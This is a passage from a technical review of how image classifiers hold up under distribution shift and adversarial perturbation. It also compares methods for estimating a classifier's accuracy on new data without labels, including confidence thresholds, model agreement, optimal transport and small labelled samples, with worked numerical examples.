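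CLIP's results fit this explanation. On artificial changes, such as noise and altered textures, the same CLIP model kept only 67.6% of its accuracy. A vision transformer trained on 300 million images without captions kept 70.9% on artificial changes but only 66.2% on natural ones. CLIP's advantage was therefore confined to the natural changes, which are probably well represented on the web. The LAION-C paper raises the same objection to synthetic corruptions. This evidence does not show how much of CLIP's lead on drawings comes from overlap. Removing the drawings from the collection and retraining the model would test this more directly.

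Someone who only needs to classify drawings can ignore why CLIP does well on them, but the reason matters for inputs that are rare on the web, such as scans from a new hospital machine. Success on ImageNet-Sketch is poor evidence that CLIP will do well on those scans.

### Robust accuracy under distribution shift

The tests above measure ordinary accuracy on new images. Li and colleagues built OODRobustBench to test whether resistance to adversarial attacks also holds when the data changes. They tested 706 models, taking 187 from RobustBench and other published work and training the rest themselves.

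The benchmark has 23 data shifts. Eight are newly collected or restyled test sets, including CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and 15 are synthetic corruptions. For each shift, the attacker starts from a shifted image and makes the type of change that the model was trained to resist. Six further tests use ordinary test images and attacks that the model did not see in training. Two of these use a larger limit or a different $\ell_p$ distance, and the other four include recolouring and warping the image.

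The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy, in percentage points, for the three groups of models. The last two columns give the highest robust accuracy, in percent, that Li and colleagues predict existing methods can reach.

| Models | Loss, data shifts | Loss, new attacks | Average loss | Ceiling, data shifts | Ceiling, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 18 | 18 | 18 | 66 | 52 |
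| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 42 | 31 | 71 | 35 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 | 22 | 24 | 43 | 52 |

More robust models tended to lose more. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy on the standard test set had 70.8% there, but its average fell to 40.1%, a loss of about 31 points. The weakest adversarially trained model listed lost about 18 points, falling from 43.3% to 25.1%. Some very large losses do not show up in the averages. One method lost 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9.

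For most data shifts, robust accuracy on the standard test set predicted robust accuracy on the shifted one. For the newly collected CIFAR-10 sets, the fitted line was $0.64r - 6.3$, where $r$ is the robust accuracy on the standard set in percent, and it explained 99% of the variation. For corruptions, the line was $0.79r - 4.2$. Among the CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy showed no evident correlation with robust accuracy under shift.

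The ceilings come from extending these lines to $r = 100$. The two CIFAR-10 lines give about 58% and 75%, which average to 66%. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress with existing methods will probably not produce models that stay robust when the data changes.

That conclusion depends on the lines staying straight well beyond the data, since the best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of only 71%. Li and colleagues fitted their lines on the ordinary scale. A rising line on the probit scale has no such ceiling, because accuracy on the new data approaches 100% as accuracy on the old data does. Results on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set already show some of this curvature, as the straight line from Recht and colleagues predicts 93.6% for their best model, which scored 95.5%. The ceilings are therefore better read as a sign of how slowly robustness under shift has improved than as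 a limit on what is possible.

Predictions for new attacks were less reliable. Robust accuracy under the familiar attack explained 98% of the variation in robust accuracy when only the perturbation limit increased, but 10% or less for some attacks outside the $\ell_p$ family, including one that warps the image. Some training methods also did far better than the line predicts. A CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues ranked 70th under the familiar attack, with 53.8% robust accuracy, but averaged 46.2% under the new attacks. The model ranked first under the familiar attack averaged 35.8%. In a separate comparison, the training method used by Pang and colleagues had an effective robustness of 16 points against new attacks.

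## Estimating accuracy without labels

Testing a classifier on newly collected data requires labels, which are often missing when someone wants to use it in a new setting. A hospital that buys a new scanner soon has thousands of scans from it, but specialists may need weeks to label enough of them. Accuracy estimation is an attempt to predict the classifier's accuracy on the new data from the unlabelled data, the classifier and labelled validation data from the same source as the training data.

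### Why every method needs an assumption

Unlabelled data shows how often each kind of input occurs, but not which labels are right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the classifier, one can work out its accuracy on new data only if the available information determines how likely each label is for every new input. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

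Suppose a classifier labels an image "phone" if it detects a keypad and "radio" otherwise. Half of the validation images show phones. Keypads appear on 90% of the phones and 30% of the radios, so 60% of the images show a keypad and the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the new data, 84% of the images show a keypad.

One explanation, called label shift, is that phones have become more common but look the same as before. Phones must then make up 90% of the new images, and accuracy is 88%. Another is covariate shift in the strict sense, where each input keeps the same label probabilities. As in the validation data, 75% of images with a keypad then show phones and 87.5% of those without show radios, so accuracy is 77%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. If neither has to hold, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

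Researchers who assume covariate shift give more weight to the validation images that resemble the new ones. This cannot work for sketches if the validation data contains none. The assumption itself may seem safe for photographs, because a phone has the same label wherever someone photographs it.

### Estimates based on confidence

The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence on the new data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that this is too optimistic, because networks are often overconfident, but that the change in average confidence is useful. The method it proposed, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy:

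$$\hat\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha_{\text{val}} - (\bar c_{\text{val}} - \bar c_{\text{new}})$$

If validation accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 95% on the validation data to 80% on the test data, the estimated test accuracy is 75%. The method assumes that accuracy and confidence fall by the same amount.

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy as the share of new images whose confidence exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of validation images above it equals the validation accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 90% on 1,000 validation images, the method picks a threshold that 900 of them exceed. If 720 of 1,000 new images exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

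The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table continues the example with invented counts.

| Data | Above, right | Above, wrong | Below, right | Below, wrong | Estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 860 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| New | 620 | 100 | 30 | 250 | 72% | 65% |

On the validation data, the 40 wrong answers above the threshold balance the 40 right answers below it. The two counts differ on the new data, which makes the estimate 7 points too high. The method therefore works only if the two counts stay roughly equal.

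Garg and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy for a DenseNet-121 network. They used an entropy score, which depends on all the softmax outputs rather than only the largest, and rescaled the logits to make confidence match accuracy on the validation data. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet and 3.9 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.8 and 11.1 for difference of confidences.

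The errors were much larger when a known class contained new kinds of members, such as poodles in a "dog" class learned from terriers. On four such data sets, the average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points for thresholded confidence and 21.2 to 29.3 points for difference of confidences.

### Agreement between models

Two networks can agree on an image without anyone knowing its label. *Agreement-on-the-Line* uses this to recover the line that relates clean accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. The procedure needs several networks:

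1. For every pair of networks, measure how often they give the same label on the validation data and on the new data.
2. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line through them.
3. Apply the same line to each network's validation accuracy.

The last step works because the two lines nearly coincide in many experiments. For ImageNet-V2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For ResNet-152, the agreement line predicts $0.972 \times 0.782 - 0.274 = 0.486$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68.7%, 1.7 points above the measured value.

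A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Let $a_i$ be network $i$'s validation accuracy and $g_{ij}$ its agreement with network $j$, both on the probit scale, and let a prime mark the values on new data. If $u$ is the slope of the line, then

$$\tfrac12(a'_i + a'_j) = g'_{ij} + u\Big(\tfrac12(a_i+a_j) - g_{ij}\Big).$$

Each pair of networks gives one such equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for the unknown accuracies. The estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2. The networks can also be copies saved during a single training run, but the average errors then rose to 2.2 and 3.6 points.

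This method can be checked without labels by seeing whether agreement follows a line. In the experiments, where agreement was not linear, accuracy was not linear either. On the tissue slides in Camelyon17, the agreement line explained only 23% of the variation and the accuracy line 26%. The method's average error there was 5.5 points, still lower than the 11.9 points for thresholded confidence.

Nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide. They coincide for neural networks but not for older methods such as random forests. The slopes also differed noticeably on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, where the average error was 3.9 points.

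### Class proportions and small changes

A network can be confident about every image and still predict one label far too often. Optimal transport methods account for this by matching each softmax output to a label. The matched labels have the same proportions as the validation labels, and the matching minimizes the total mismatch. The average mismatch is the estimated error.

Suppose half of the validation images show phones and half show radios, and a network labels 80 of 100 new images as phones and 20 as radios, all with complete confidence. Thresholded confidence estimates 100% accuracy. Optimal transport estimates 70%, because it has to match 30 of the "phone" predictions to radio labels. If half of the new images show phones, accuracy can be at most 70%. But if 80 of them show phones, the optimal transport estimate could be 30 points too low, since every prediction may be right. The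 thresholded version of optimal transport counts the images whose mismatch is above a limit, instead of averaging the mismatches.

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) also argue for combining confidence with the spread of predicted labels. They favour the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of softmax outputs. With ten equally common classes, its scaled value is 1 for a network that is certain of every answer and predicts all labels equally often, but only 0.32 for one that is certain every image belongs to the same class. They found that such methods work less well when some classes are far more common than others in the new data.

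Neighbourhood invariance makes slightly altered copies of each new image and measures how often the network gives them the same label. A network whose labels change easily is probably less accurate on those images. The score can be used to compare networks or data sets, but it is not itself an accuracy.

### Results on 29 data sets

Early studies tested these methods on different networks and data, mostly corrupted images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 data sets using 1,444 trained models. For each data set, it ranked the models by each method's score and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. The table gives some of the results.

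| Data set | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Thresholded transport | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruption) | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.818 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.845 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.503 | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.530 | 0.818 |
| iWildCam | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.540 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 0.668 | −0.513 |
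| Waterbirds | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 | −0.883 | −0.194 |
| CelebA | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0.027 |
| CheXpert | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | −0.853 | −0.786 |

Agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, while thresholded confidence did so on 19 and thresholded transport on 18. Two of the 29 are collections of text, product reviews and online comments, and agreement and thresholded confidence both passed 0.7 on them. No method was reliable on all the data sets, and a user without labels can't easily tell whether new data is more like CIFAR-10-C or CheXpert.

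The high correlations on ImageNet-V2 are limited evidence for the methods, because clean accuracy alone ranks models almost perfectly on that set, and both agreement and thresholded confidence start from validation accuracy. The nuclear norm, which does not use validation accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.260. The ten methods compared do not include clean accuracy, so the comparison does not show how much each method adds to it.

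Accuracy estimates can also have large errors despite a high rank correlation with the true accuracies. If three models have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% and a method estimates 90, 91 and 92%, the rank correlation is 1 even though every estimate is at least 12 points too high.

Averages over methods can also mislead. One method, based on average energy, had a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 data sets. On CIFAR-10-C, the other nine methods averaged 0.921, but this method's −0.832 lowered the average of all ten to 0.746. Reversing the method's score would not reliably fix this, because its correlation changed sign on some of the hardest data sets, including CheXpert.

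### Spurious correlations

The last three data sets in the table test for spurious correlations, which are links between a class and an irrelevant feature that hold in the training data but may fail elsewhere. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training data are women, but the test set contains only blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because networks confidently label these men "not blond".

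A second problem is that each of these test sets contains only one class, while optimal transport assumes the same class proportions as in the validation set. Suppose 20% of the validation faces are blond and the test set contains only blond men. A network that calls 20% of these men blond matches the validation proportions. If it is confident, its estimated accuracy is close to 100%, but its true accuracy is 20%. A network that labels all of them correctly gets an estimate of about 20%. This reversal probably explains most of the strongly negative correlations for the transport methods.

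Yu and colleagues checked whether single-class test sets alone make other methods fail. They used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches without such strong spurious correlations, and tested five methods on each of its seven classes separately. The five methods had an average correlation between 0.64 and 0.79 on every class. Spurious correlations therefore seem to be the main problem for methods that do not rely on class proportions.

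Garg and colleagues prove for a simple task that thresholded confidence can estimate accuracy despite some spurious correlations. Suppose a network scores each image by adding the evidence from the object to the evidence from the background. The object's evidence for the right class is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. The background adds 0.5 if it suggests the right class and subtracts 0.5 if it suggests the wrong one. The network is right when the total is positive, and its confidence depends on how far the total is from zero.

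With helpful backgrounds, every answer is right and the total is at least 0.6. With misleading backgrounds, 40% of the answers are wrong, and 40% of the totals lie within 0.2 of zero. A threshold of 0.2 therefore estimates accuracy correctly for any share of misleading backgrounds. For example, if that share rises from 10% to 90%, true and estimated accuracy both fall from 96% to 64%.

The estimate fails if the objects also become harder to recognise. If their evidence varies only between 0.1 and 0.6, the network misclassifies 80% of images with misleading backgrounds, but only 60% of those images have totals within 0.2 of zero. When 90% of images have misleading backgrounds, true accuracy is 28% but the estimate is 46%. The estimate is too high because more of the network's answers are confident and wrong than hesitant and right.

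### Attacked images

None of the 29 data sets contains images that an attacker has altered. *ODP-Bench* lists ImageNet-A as adversarial, but its photographs are unaltered.

Attacks should make these methods' estimates especially inaccurate. Suppose an attacker makes a network label every phone as a radio and every radio as a phone, with the usual confidence. If the two classes are equally common, the network's outputs look the same as on clean data. Any method that uses only those outputs will predict clean accuracy, even though every answer is wrong. Spratling's baseline network is close to this case. Nearly all its answers on attacked images were wrong but confident enough to pass the rejection threshold, so thresholded confidence would probably give an estimated accuracy above 90%.

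Comparing several networks might expose an adversarial attack, because an image that fools one network may not fool another in the same way. Testing invariance to small changes might also help if the attacked images lie close to a decision boundary, where such changes can alter the label. But an attacker who knows about these checks could search for images that fool all the networks and keep their wrong labels when slightly altered.

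An alarm for falling accuracy has the same weakness. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed one for networks that keep adjusting themselves to new inputs. It flags answers whose confidence is below a threshold. For classification errors, their bound amounts to

$$\text{new error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share flagged in new data} - \text{share flagged but right in validation data}.$$

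If the network flags 30% of new answers, and 4% of validation answers were correct but flagged, the new error rate is at least 26%. The alarm sounds when this lower bound, after allowing for chance, exceeds the validation error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

The bound holds as long as any increase in flagged right answers is no larger than the share of wrong answers that are not flagged. Under that condition, Schirmer and colleagues can limit the chance of a false alarm, but they cannot guarantee that the alarm will detect a failure. When the network is highly confident on attacked images, it flags few answers and the alarm does not go off, even though the condition holds.

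### Proposals from 2026

A much larger model can provide evidence from outside the network. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rescales CLIP's outputs to make its confidence comparable with the network's, then averages the two sets of outputs, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. Each image's score measures how well the network's output matches this average. As in thresholded confidence, a threshold from the validation data turns the scores into an accuracy estimate.

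Over 18 test collections, the new method had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for thresholded transport and 8.45 for thresholded confidence. It was best on only six. On handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for difference of confidences.

CLIP's outputs also seem to explain only part of the result. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, slightly better than thresholded confidence. Treating CLIP's labels as correct gave an error of 10.32 points. Much of the estimate's accuracy therefore comes from the network's own outputs and the threshold, which can mislead in the ways already described.

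The comparison also shows how much published errors depend on the networks tested. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues measured an average error of about 14 points for thresholded confidence, while Garg and colleagues had measured about 4 points. Li and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference.

Another approach is to learn from models whose accuracy is already known. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict a model's accuracy from three measures of the distance between the model's training data and the new data. The network learns from a pool of reference models tested on about 2.5 million labeled synthetic images. For a new model, the method adjusts only a short list of numbers that describes that model.

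The method's accuracy estimates for five image classifiers were off by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 9.7 for the next best method. Its average error rose to 7.5 points when the reference pool contained fewer than a quarter of the tested architectures, so the method is least accurate for the newest designs. Pham and colleagues want each estimate to come with a calibrated interval, but the intervals they report, of about ±0.8 points, are for the average error and don't give the margin around a single estimate.

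Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, do not use the new data at all. Their score compares how much a model's outputs differ between related images, such as two X-rays of the same patient, and between unrelated ones:

$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference, related pairs}}{\text{average squared difference, unrelated pairs}}$$

If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.75. A high score means the outputs depend more on the patient or object than on incidental details of the image.

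Across 44 chest X-ray models and four outside data sets, the score's average rank correlation with performance was 0.715. Ranking the models by their labelled results on the original data did slightly better, at 0.727. Thresholded confidence reached only 0.380 and agreement 0.320, but both methods estimate accuracy, whereas performance here was measured by AUROC for detecting diseases. The score did better on 27 ImageNet models, with correlations between 0.905 and 0.984 on five shifted test sets, and it remained informative after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ImageNet accuracy.

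STAMP can help someone choose a model before any new data arrives. It doesn't give an accuracy figure, and a model's score is the same at every hospital, so the score can't reveal a faulty scanner at one of them.

### Labelling a small sample

Garg and colleagues describe labelling some of the new data as the straightforward way to measure accuracy, but often too expensive and slow. A small sample may be enough, however. With correct labels for $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy $\alpha$ is roughly $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

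| Accuracy in the sample | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±4.9 |
| 72% | ±8.8 | ±4.4 |
| 90% | ±5.9 | ±2.9 |

The errors of the unlabelled methods are averages, so they are comparable with the average error of a random sample rather than with these intervals. That average is about 0.8 times the sample's standard error. At 72% accuracy, this is 3.6 points for 100 labels and 1.8 for 400. About 30 labels would match the 6.5-point average error of Li and colleagues' method. Matching the best results of unlabelled methods would take far more labels, about 2,000 for the 0.8-point error that Garg and colleagues measured on natural shifts of ImageNet.

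Measuring accuracy on a labelled sample also works under any kind of shift, including attacks and spurious correlations, because it requires no assumption about how the data has changed. The sample must be random and its labels reliable. Estimating accuracy without labels is most attractive when the data keeps changing, because otherwise someone has to keep labelling new samples.

Choosing between models with similar accuracy takes more labels. Suppose two models differ by 3 points in accuracy, and on 15% of the images one model is right and the other is wrong. If both are tested on the same 400 labelled images, the interval for the difference is about ±3.8 points, so the sample may not show which model is better.

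Confidence scores can also make an accuracy estimate from a small labeled sample more precise. In the earlier example, 72% of the new images lay above the confidence threshold and true accuracy was 65%. Labeling a simple random sample of 100 images would give an interval of about ±9.3 points. Labeling 72 random images from above the threshold and 28 from below it narrows the interval to about ±6.6 points, because the classifier's correctness varies less within each group. If confidence doesn't predict correctness, as may happen on attacked images, the interval is about as wide as for a simple random sample, and the estimate is still unbiased.
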